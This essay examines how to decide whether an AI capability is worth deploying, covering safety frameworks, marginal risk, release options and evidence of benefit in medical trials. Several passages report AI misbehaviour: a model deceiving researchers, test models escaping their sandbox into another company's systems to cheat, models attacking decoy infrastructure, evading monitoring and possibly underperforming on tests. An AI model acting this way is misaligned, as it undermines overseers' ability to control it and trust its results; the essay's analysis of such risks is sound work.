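# Deciding whether an AI capability is worth deploying

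## What safety evaluations and access controls leave undecided

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or recommending a treatment for a patient. The company that built the system usually decides whether to put a new capability into use, though the decision may also fall to a hospital or bank that buys the system, or a regulator with the power to refuse it. Since 2023, the large AI developers have developed procedures for part of this decision. They test new models for dangerous abilities, add protections where the tests raise concern, and limit the riskiest functions to selected customers. These procedures address how much harm a system might do, and in whose hands. Whoever makes the decision must also judge whether the system does enough good to justify the remaining harm and the money and effort it takes, which requires a different kind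 of evidence.

### The basic terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain is considering an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. One of its capabilities is recognising when two drugs interact badly. Deployment means putting that capability into use, whether for every customer on the chain's website or only for its own pharmacists. It also includes use inside the company that built the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often run their most advanced systems internally first. Outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases.

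A safety evaluation tests whether a system can cause, or tends to cause, a specified harm. At the pharmacy, testers might pose as customers and ask the assistant to help them forge a prescription. A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks the assistant's answer to the forger. An access control is a safeguard that restricts who may use a capability, for what and under which checks. The chain might let only logged-in pharmacists ask about controlled drugs.

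Safety evaluations and access controls leave some residual risk. A forger may find wording that gets past the filter, or the model may give a wrong answer about an interaction that no tester thought to ask about. Engineers in older safety-critical industries assume that some such risk will always remain, and they name a "risk owner" who must either accept it or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes adopting this practice for AI. The risk owner there would have many failures to consider. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, in which leading models broke their developers' rules.

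### How a company safety framework works

Many developers have written these elements into a published framework. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the typical one, the company first names an ability that would make severe harm easier to bring about, usually help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. It then sets a level of that ability, called the capability threshold, and tests its models against it. A model that stays below the threshold needs only the ordinary protections. If a model crosses it, the company has to add stronger protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company releases the model if it judges these safeguards sufficient and otherwise holds it back.

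All twelve frameworks contained deployment safeguards of some kind, but only nine contained capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine contained conditions for halting a deployment. Anthropic (2026), whose policy dates from September 2023, calls the underlying principle "if-then" commitments. It has since revised that policy, keeping thresholds but replacing fixed levels of safeguards with a requirement for an argued case for safety.

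OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model as of September 2026, reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automatic classifiers, were meant to catch some of the requests it did not refuse. OpenAI judged the combined safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after saying so, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

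### Three questions

By then, OpenAI had decided that the model was safe enough with the new safeguards, and that the public could use all but certain functions. These are separate decisions, and most frameworks cover safety at much greater length than access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds determine what a developer must do as its models improve, but settle little about who downstream may obtain the capability.

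The third question is whether the capability is worth deploying, and the threshold-and-safeguard sequence has no step for it. OpenAI intends Astra to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But the figures it published before the release covered only Astra's skill at attack and the strength of its protections. It published no estimate of how many flaws defenders would repair with Astra that they would otherwise have missed.

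A firm "no" to the first question can end the matter. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that later the same month OpenAI cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. A "yes" settles much less. Two invented cases show how widely the answers can differ.

A program can pass its safety tests and need no access restrictions, yet still not be worth deploying. For example, a company might build a program that draws up revision timetables for school pupils. Testers find nothing wrong with it. It contains no dangerous knowledge, stores no personal data and cannot act outside its own window, so nobody sees a reason to restrict who uses it. But pupils who follow the timetables get the same marks as pupils who don't, and each user spends ten minutes a day filling in the program's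 forms. If 100,000 pupils use it over a school year of 190 days, they lose more than three million hours in total, and their schools also pay for the licence.

The second case is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of every 10,000 patients in the hospitals concerned, 2,000 die under existing care. With the system, earlier treatment saves 340 of them, but bad recommendations that doctors fail to catch kill 40 patients who would otherwise have lived, so deaths fall to 1,700. Access should fairly obviously be limited to doctors who can check the recommendations. A safety test for dangerous recommendations alone would easily detect them, and a rule against any tool whose own errors kill patients would keep the system out. Yet there is a strong case for deploying it, provided the figures hold up and no other option would save as many people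 with fewer errors.

Buyers sometimes settle the third question by abandoning a useless product, but not always. The school that pays for the timetables may never run the comparison that would show they don't help, and the pupils who lose the time did not choose the program. With a capability such as Astra's, the people affected can be even further removed from the buyer, since a person whose bank is breached in an AI-assisted attack had no part in the purchase. Buyers judge what a product is worth to them and have little reason to consider the harm it does to everyone else.

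A better objection is that calling a capability "safe enough" already involves judging its benefit. People accept the dangers of cars because cars are useful, but would not accept a toy that killed as many. This seems right as a description of how people think about risk, but it makes the gap in the frameworks harder to excuse. If the acceptable risk depends on the benefit, someone has to estimate the benefit, and capability thresholds don't make anyone responsible for doing so. A few developers acknowledge the point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from xAI's framework allowing that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risk a benchmark indicates, for example where trusted defenders would gain more than attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states the aim that the benefits of the company's models exceed their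 costs to the world. Anthropic would still need a method for finding out whether a given deployment meets that aim.

### Why a capability test does not measure risk

The international standard on safety that Ziosi and colleagues use as their guide defines risk by two things, the probability of harm and its severity. A capability test yields neither. For deliberate misuse, a rough expression for the expected harm in a year is

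expected harm = N × p × H

where N is the number of serious attempts, p the chance that an attempt made with the system's help succeeds, and H the harm that each success does. A capability test bears on p, and only on those steps of the attempt that the testers tried. If a developer releases the same model to a hundred times as many would-be attackers, the expected harm rises a hundredfold, other things being equal, and the test score does not move. (Some of that harm would have happened without the model. What the deployment adds is its marginal risk.)

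Much of p depends on things outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm, and the ladder is everything that helps the actor get there, including expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. AI can add rungs to the ladder, for example by explaining how to enrich uranium, but it does not supply the centrifuges. The same explanation is therefore of little use to a lone amateur but might help a state with a half-built programme a good deal.

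In one study that CSIS reports, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about one in three of the group with the model. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-step task. The laboratory result is more relevant to the risk, because a protocol harms nobody until someone carries it out. It is still only weak reassurance, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and the models in it are now well over a year old. Anthropic's own tests are also inconclusive. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them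 isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are out before the results come in.

A high score can therefore overstate the danger, but a low score can also understate it. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to dismiss.

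What a system can do also differs from its propensity, or what it tends to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat. OpenAI then built a test with decoys to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking, so a ranking based on capability alone would have wrongly suggested that Astra was more likely to cause trouble.

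That zero holds only for a simulated environment, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers instruct it to. Propensity also changes with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers AI agents that deal with agents from other organisations, where the mix of counterparties keeps changing and earlier results become outdated. The less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more it has to rely on capability tests, which are the evidence least directly connected to actual harm.

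### Why low risk is not a benefit

Suppose that all these difficulties disappeared, and a developer could show that the expected harm from a system was nil. Nothing in the product N × p × H counts anything good, so the result would still leave the value of the system open. In the simplest terms,

net value = benefit − cost − expected harm

and with the last term at zero, the sign of the answer depends on the other two. The revision timetables have a benefit of zero and a cost above zero. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure as one in which release may go ahead once the risk is acceptable. That makes acceptable risk a condition of release. It does not supply a reason for it.

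Safeguards can reduce a capability's benefit as well as its harm. In the extreme case, a model that refused every request would pass any misuse test but be useless. Real safeguards have milder effects. Confining an AI agent to a sealed environment limits the damage it can do, but Bengio and colleagues note that it also rules out some of the tasks the agent could complete. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Access controls can also reduce the benefit. If a hospital restricts the sepsis system to its two most senior doctors, it may prevent most of the 40 deaths but lose most of the 340 rescues, because patients can develop sepsis when neither doctor is on shift. A developer that tightens a safeguard after a worrying test therefore needs to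 re-estimate the benefit as well as the risk.

A decision that takes in all three questions has five steps:

1. Set out the options, including not deploying, and what would happen under each.
2. Test whether the capability brings a real benefit to the people who are supposed to gain from it.
3. Count the harms and costs, including those that fall on people who never use the system.
4. Weigh the benefits against the harms and costs, and compare the options.
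5. Release in stages, with results named beforehand that would lead to restriction or withdrawal.

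## Setting out the options and the baseline

The first step begins with a written statement of the capability, its intended use, its users, and the other people it will affect. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in software. "Cybersecurity" would be too broad a name for this capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, points out that another tool may replace such a model for finding flaws but not for breaking into systems or installing repairs. The intended use might be to help software maintainers fix flaws before attackers find them. The users would be security staff and volunteers who maintain free software. The other people affected would include patients whose records are on a hospital's servers, and volunteers who don't use the tool but have to sort through the flaw reports its users send them.

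The statement also needs to cover misuse that the company can foresee. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, although under existing standards they should look well beyond the customer. One such standard, applied to self-driving cars, includes pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers among the people affected. Under the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company outlines each advanced model's intended uses, anticipated benefits and planned type of release. It makes sense to do this early, because someone who writes down the benefits after testing can easily fit them to whatever the model did well.

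### The release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) helped establish the idea that release is a scale, from models that never leave the company to models that anyone can download. Meta's framework lists five points on this scale: use by Meta's own staff, release to vetted outsiders, a trial with a small percentage of product users, wide release inside its products, and publication of the weights. A full list of options also includes withholding the model, temporarily or permanently, and offering a product that does less.

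| Option | Effect on benefit | Effect on risk | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | None; people keep what they use now | None from use, though thieves may still steal the model | Yes |
| Delay | Arrives later | Arrives later, perhaps after defences improve | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Internal use only | Reaches outsiders only through the company's other work | Little public misuse; the model may still misbehave | Largely |
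| Vetted users | High if the right people get access | Fewer potential attackers; some access may leak | Yes, for future use |
| Narrower product | Keeps some uses and gives up others | Removes the harms of the missing functions | Yes, for future use |
| General access via the company's servers | Broad | More misuse and accidents, which the company can monitor | Yes, for future use |
| Published weights | Broad, and users can adapt the model and keep their data private | Users can remove safeguards unobserved | No |

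The last two rows differ most in what the company can do about a mistake. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a developer that hosts the model for a few selected customers can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. Once weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies. But publication also has benefits that are hard to match with hosting. In fields such as healthcare and finance, for example, an organisation can run an open model on its own machines and never send confidential data to the developer (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024).

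Limiting a model to internal use is less cautious than it sounds. Meta's framework treats misuse as more likely once outsiders have access, but loss of control over the model as about equally likely under internal deployment and any other kind.

Vetting users means deciding whom to admit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes access tiers based on people's purposes, from learning to frontier work, with regulators running them. Any such scheme will shut out some people who would have used the capability well. Commey adds that hosted access may be too expensive for some people and may expose users' prompts to the provider.

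Companies can combine vetting with delay by giving selected defenders the model first and everyone else later. For this head start to work, the defenders must finish installing their protections before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere, and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and public release follows after τ years. The chance that the head start works is then

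μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline case sets λ at 0.95, which means attackers need about a year on average. If defenders need six months on average and the public release comes after six months, the head start works about 52% of the time. Extending the window to a year raises the figure to 64%. Keeping the six-month window but halving the time defenders need raises it from 52% to 74%. These rates are assumptions, but the results suggest that a company planning a delay should find out how fast defenders can install repairs before deciding how long to wait.

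A narrower product can be as simple as an application that accepts only certain questions. Some researchers are trying to build the restriction into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that isolates particular areas of knowledge, so that a developer could serve different variants of a model to different users. Its tests separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language from general text and code. The largest models tested had five billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so it is not yet clear how well the method works at that scale.

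### Choosing a baseline

The benefit and harm of each option depend on what would happen without it. For the pharmacy chain's medicines assistant, there are at least four possible comparisons:

- **No AI.** Customers read the leaflet or search the web.
- **Current practice.** Customers telephone a pharmacist and wait, or use whatever AI they use today.
- **A cheaper non-AI remedy.** The chain hires another pharmacist for the telephone line, or installs ordinary software that checks prescriptions against a list of known interactions.
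- **AI that rivals already offer.** Customers put the same questions to a general chatbot.

For a single decision, the right baseline is the most realistic forecast of what these customers would otherwise do. That will often be current practice, adjusted for changes already under way. A rival's chatbot counts only to the extent that the chain's customers would use it. The cheaper remedy also belongs on the list of options, because the chain could choose it. If the interaction checker catches nearly all the dangerous combinations for a tenth of the price, the case for the assistant has to rest on what it adds to the checker.

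The no-AI baseline is used to measure how much risk AI has added in total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models change each step. This method suits cyberattacks, which have a long history, but works less well for loss of control over an AI system, a risk that doesn't exist without AI.

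Whichever baseline a company chooses, it should use the same one for benefits and harms. Otherwise it could make the benefits look large by comparing its product with a world without AI, and the harms look small by comparing it with a rival's product. Changing the baseline can turn a worthwhile deployment into one whose harms outweigh its benefits, even with no new evidence about the system.

### Absolute and marginal risk

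Absolute risk is the total level of risk with the capability in use. Marginal risk is that total minus the risk under the baseline, and it is usually easier to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute probabilities, but a comparison can be informative without them. The difference should still be stated in absolute terms, such as deaths per year, rather than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

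The marginal test for AI models goes back to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted to settle a dispute about open models. Critics had shown, for instance, that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, so this did not show that the model had increased the danger. They proposed a six-step analysis. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, estimates how much of the harm already occurs, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

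The test did not favour release in every case. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let people with no particular skill produce images of a specific person, even on a phone, and plausible defences were weak. The cybersecurity judgement dates from early 2024 and is weak evidence about models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" in that field.

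Kapoor and colleagues compared open models mainly with closed ones and with older technology. Developers soon began comparing their models with competitors' models too. Of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's 2025 framework went furthest, reserving its critical level for cases where a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this meant that no model with an equally dangerous rival would reach the critical level. The 2026 version mostly uses a different criterion, whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario, although part of the critical level keeps the older wording.

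According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Even a careful comparison at release can become outdated, because users of an open model may later train away its protections.

### Whether withholding achieves anything

The argument for marginal reasoning is that a decision should be judged by what it changes. If attackers can get an equally capable model from someone else, withholding this one barely hinders them, while legitimate users lose its benefits. A company that keeps expensive safeguards in that case may be spending money without making anyone much safer.

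How far this holds depends on who can get the substitute. In Commey's model, the capability that release adds for a given group by time t is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is the usefulness of the model to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The baseline case assumes that well-resourced attackers need about a year on average to find one, and ordinary defenders nearly a year and a half. After two years, release would therefore add about 15% of the model's full usefulness for the attackers and 25% for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers, who have no other route to such a model, it would add nearly 100%. "Others already supply it" may thus be a fair argument about a foreign intelligence agency and a poor one about a teenager with a grudge.

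The same formula also reduces the estimated benefit. At that date, release adds a capability for only 25% of defenders, because the rest would have had a substitute anyway. A developer that argues its model adds little risk because rivals offer the same thing must accept that it probably adds little benefit too. The model may still do some good by lowering prices or reaching people whom rivals exclude, but the developer has to show that it does, and that the lower prices or wider reach don't also help attackers.

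Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which matching a rival's weaker safeguards would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidents differ from misuse because they increase with the number of people exposed. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to a million users, a second chatbot that does the same to another million roughly doubles the harm.

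A more general objection is that total risk can climb without limit even if every developer applies the test correctly. Suppose the test allows each new model to raise existing risk by 5%. If fifteen releases each add the full 5%, the risk doubles even though every model passed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the growth exponential. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* observes that a developer can also pass the test more easily by releasing smaller improvements more often.

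A reader's comment on that post calculates how little each developer may appear to contribute to the risk. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, any such AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned enough to do so, and the first one built decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one company, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Each company can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points, given the other two, but if all three stopped, the risk from them would fall by 89 points. The commenter meant to correct the post's arithmetic, which had put one developer's share of the risk much higher, but the corrected figures strengthen the objection.

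The three companies go wrong by treating one another's behaviour as fixed. If one company's restraint would lead the others to hold back, or give a government time to act, the effect of its decision is much larger than three points, and a proper marginal estimate would include it. If the others would carry on regardless, the three-point figure is correct. Developers rarely know which situation they are in, and a company eager to release has a reason to assume that the others would carry on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the danger that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator with authority over all three has the better option of restraining them together.

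Other industries use marginal tests with fewer of these problems. According to Williams and colleagues, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule permits no increase in danger, and new signalling equipment usually replaces the old, whereas a new AI model is generally added to those already in use.

A fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would show the accumulated increase in risk. The Frontier Model Forum objects that it could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. That is a reason not to make it the only test, but developers can still report against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies say which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it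 becomes unacceptable. Marginal risk can then help a company choose between its options, while total risk shows whether the industry as a whole has created too much.

### How a missing option decides the result

An assessment with accurate estimates can still reach the wrong answer if it leaves out the best option. Suppose that general release of the flaw-finding model would bring $100 million in benefits and $60 million in harms, while restricting it to vetted defenders would bring $80 million in benefits and $10 million in harms. If the company compares general release only with permanent withholding, general release comes out $40 million ahead. But vetted access is the better choice, with a net benefit of $70 million.

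The same omission can also lead to excessive caution. If the harms of general release were $120 million, comparing only the two extremes would favour withholding, and the $70 million from vetted access would be lost. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed release a false dichotomy for similar reasons. Comparing release with permanent withholding is particularly misleading when the realistic alternative is a six-month delay, because it credits release with years of benefits that would have arrived anyway.

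It is hard to know in advance which options can safely be ignored. Commey compared controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions, and found that each was best under some assumptions. How often each was best depended strongly on the range of values used in the model, so those frequencies can't be used to identify the best option in practice. Kapoor and colleagues say analysts should not presume that closed release is safer without examining how well its protections work.

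Some options also take time to prepare. A company cannot offer a version without the dangerous knowledge if it never trained one, or release the model to vetted hospitals next week if nobody has started vetting them. If it lists its options only after the model is finished, general release and withholding may be the only ones left.

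## Testing whether the capability brings a real benefit

Once the options and the baseline are written down, the second step is to find out whether the capability helps the people it is meant to benefit. Developers usually have plenty of test scores by this point, but these measure the system's performance, not whether people are better off after using it.

### From a test score to a better outcome

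An AI system that suggests diagnoses to hospital doctors, for example, helps patients only if four conditions hold, and each needs its own evidence. The system must be accurate on those patients, doctors must consult it, its suggestions must change some decisions, and the changed decisions must improve the patients' health.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Good test scores lead to accurate suggestions for real patients | Results on a fair sample of the hospital's own patients, including those with nothing seriously wrong |
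| Doctors use the system | Records of how often they consult it, and for which patients |
| Use changes decisions | A comparison of decisions by doctors with and without it |
| Changed decisions improve outcomes | A comparison of deaths, complications or recovery times between the two groups' patients |

Much of a system's potential benefit can be lost before it reaches patients. Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 200 of every 1,000 patients, and the system would name the right disease for 80% of those, or 160. If doctors consult it for 60% of patients, that leaves 96. If they accept its correction half the time, 48 more patients get the right diagnosis. The system is also wrong about some of the 800 patients whom the doctors had diagnosed correctly. At the same rates of accuracy and use, doctors see a wrong suggestion for 96 of them, and if they accept one in ten, about 10 patients lose a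 correct diagnosis. The net gain is 38 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If a correct diagnosis improves the health of one in four of those patients, fewer than ten in every 1,000 benefit.

Even that estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the system is as accurate on the cases doctors get wrong as on the others, and some cases are hard for everyone. By the same calculation, raising the system's accuracy from 80% to 90% would increase the net gain from 38 to 49, while persuading doctors to consult it for 90% of patients, without changing its accuracy, would increase the gain to 58.

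### Calculating the added benefit

A rough estimate of what a deployment adds needs three numbers:

added benefit = people reached × share for whom it works × gain over the next-best alternative

Suppose an office assistant reaches 1,000,000 people, works for 30% of them, and saves each of those people two hours a year, for a total of 600,000 hours. If those people already have a tool that saves them 1.5 hours a year, the assistant saves each of them only another half hour, and the total falls to 150,000 hours.

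The last term depends on the choice of baseline, which can differ between users. If only half of the 300,000 people who benefit have the older tool, the assistant adds 375,000 hours. An average doesn't show this difference, which matters when choosing between options because a company could get most of the benefit by offering the assistant only to people who have nothing comparable.

The formula also leaves out the 700,000 people for whom the assistant doesn't work. If each of them wastes 15 minutes finding that out, they lose 175,000 hours in total, more than the 150,000 hours gained when everyone has the older tool. So a good trial measures the average effect on everyone offered the assistant, including those who gave up on it. A survey of the people still using it after six months would not count those lost hours.

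### Systems that do not do what their makers claim

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that debates about AI ethics tend to focus on whether a system is fair or transparent and assume that it works. Some of the failures it describes were inevitable because the task is impossible, such as telling from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Others came from engineering mistakes, conditions that differed from those in testing, or vendors who advertised abilities their products never had.

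*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that predict something about a person's future and use the prediction to make a decision, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. It argues that such a system can predict accurately and still do no good. A school might learn which pupils are likely to drop out but have no way to keep them there. The system may also predict the wrong thing. A model trained on arrest records predicts who will be arrested, which is only loosely related to who will commit a crime.

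Both papers deal mainly with older and narrower systems. The complaint that a product cannot do its task at all is a weaker starting assumption for the leading models of 2026. The argument about prediction and decision applies better to these models because it never depended on the model being bad. As accuracy improves, a failure is more likely to come from another step between the model's output and the intended benefit.

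### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing difficult medical cases. Many medical AI models receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead first selects questions for the patient, then selects tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as the results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

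An earlier version appears in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). In it, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between the most likely ones, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

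The researchers tested the system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them for their difficulty and teaching value. A doctor or an AI system began with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and released a finding only in reply to a specific request. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment.

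In the main result of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. Doctors without textbooks and online references scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On another set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

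MAI-DxO's lead shrinks as the comparison gets closer to ordinary practice, from 61 percentage points over doctors without references to 47 over doctors with them, and to 33 on the emergency cases. These gaps are still large, but the study compared the system only with individual doctors, and the 21 in the 2025 version were all generalists. A generalist would often refer a patient with such an unusual case to a specialist. The next-best alternative to the system is then a slower route through several experts, and nobody measured how accurate that route is.

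Another alternative is an ordinary AI model without the panel. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model on its own was right 78.6% of the time, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case in tests and visits. With the panel, it was right 81.9% of the time, at $4,735 per case. The gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but the saving was too large for that. A hospital that already had o3 could therefore expect the panel to make diagnosis cheaper, but had little reason to expect better diagnoses. The panel improved the accuracy of weaker models more.

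### What the simulation leaves unproved

The simulation was careful. When someone asked for a test the original doctors never ordered, the model with the case file made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have revealed that the test wouldn't help find the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

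The main weakness is the choice of patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal cases involved a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. In ordinary practice that rate could matter more than the 83%. Suppose one patient in 100 has a rare disease, and the system detects 83% of those cases but also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients it would find 83 true cases and raise 495 false alarms, each of which might lead to a scan or a biopsy. The 5% is invented, but a hospital would need to know the real figure before using the system on patients. The emergency cases make the test more realistic, though they are still simulations.

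Real patients also forget things and describe their symptoms in their own words, whereas the simulated ones replied in clear clinical language. The cost estimates used one American health system's price list and a flat $300 for each visit. They left out pain, delay and the danger of the tests. Because no patients received treatment, the study couldn't show that a correct diagnosis led to a better outcome.

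It also tested the AI and the doctors separately, although hospitals are likely to have doctors using the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a design with at least three groups: people working alone with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They devised it to measure how much a model helps someone do harm, but it works equally well for benefits. They define two ratios,

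U = HAI / H and S = HAI / max(H, AI)

where H is the performance of people alone, AI that of the system alone, and HAI that of the two together. Suppose doctors alone are right 60% of the time, the AI 80%, and doctors with the AI 75%. Then U is 1.25, so the doctors clearly gain from the tool. But S is about 0.94, which means that the combination does worse than the AI by itself, presumably because doctors sometimes overrule it when it is right. A trial without the AI-alone group would miss this, and a trial without the combined group would have promised the hospital 80%.

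Some research has moved closer to practice. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes experiments in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the written records of emergency patients the hospital had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. This should show how well the system works with real patients, but a further study would be needed to show whether doctors make better decisions when they use it.

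Choosing a treatment may also be harder for AI than naming the disease. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine leading models 2,005 decisions from cancer care. For 35.7% of the 1,586 items that came from treatment guidelines, no model gave the right answer. Many of these failures came when a model first had to decide which part of the guidelines applied to the patient. On between 3% and 9% of items, the models named the correct next step in their reasoning but then failed to choose it.

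The results look even worse for the remaining 419 items, 66.4% of which no model got right, but this figure is less informative. The "correct" answer to each item was the treatment the patient's doctors had chosen, as described in a published case report. Journals favour unusual cases, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could be marked incorrect without being wrong.

### A trial in working clinics

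Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested an AI tool in real consultations at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool, which uses an OpenAI model, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, and the clinician decides whether to act on the warning. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

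The Penda study is much better evidence than a simulation because it shows that the tool changed what clinicians did with actual patients. OpenAI worked on the study with Penda, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it. The clinics also had to work to get staff to use the tool, so a clinic that only installs the software shouldn't expect the same results.

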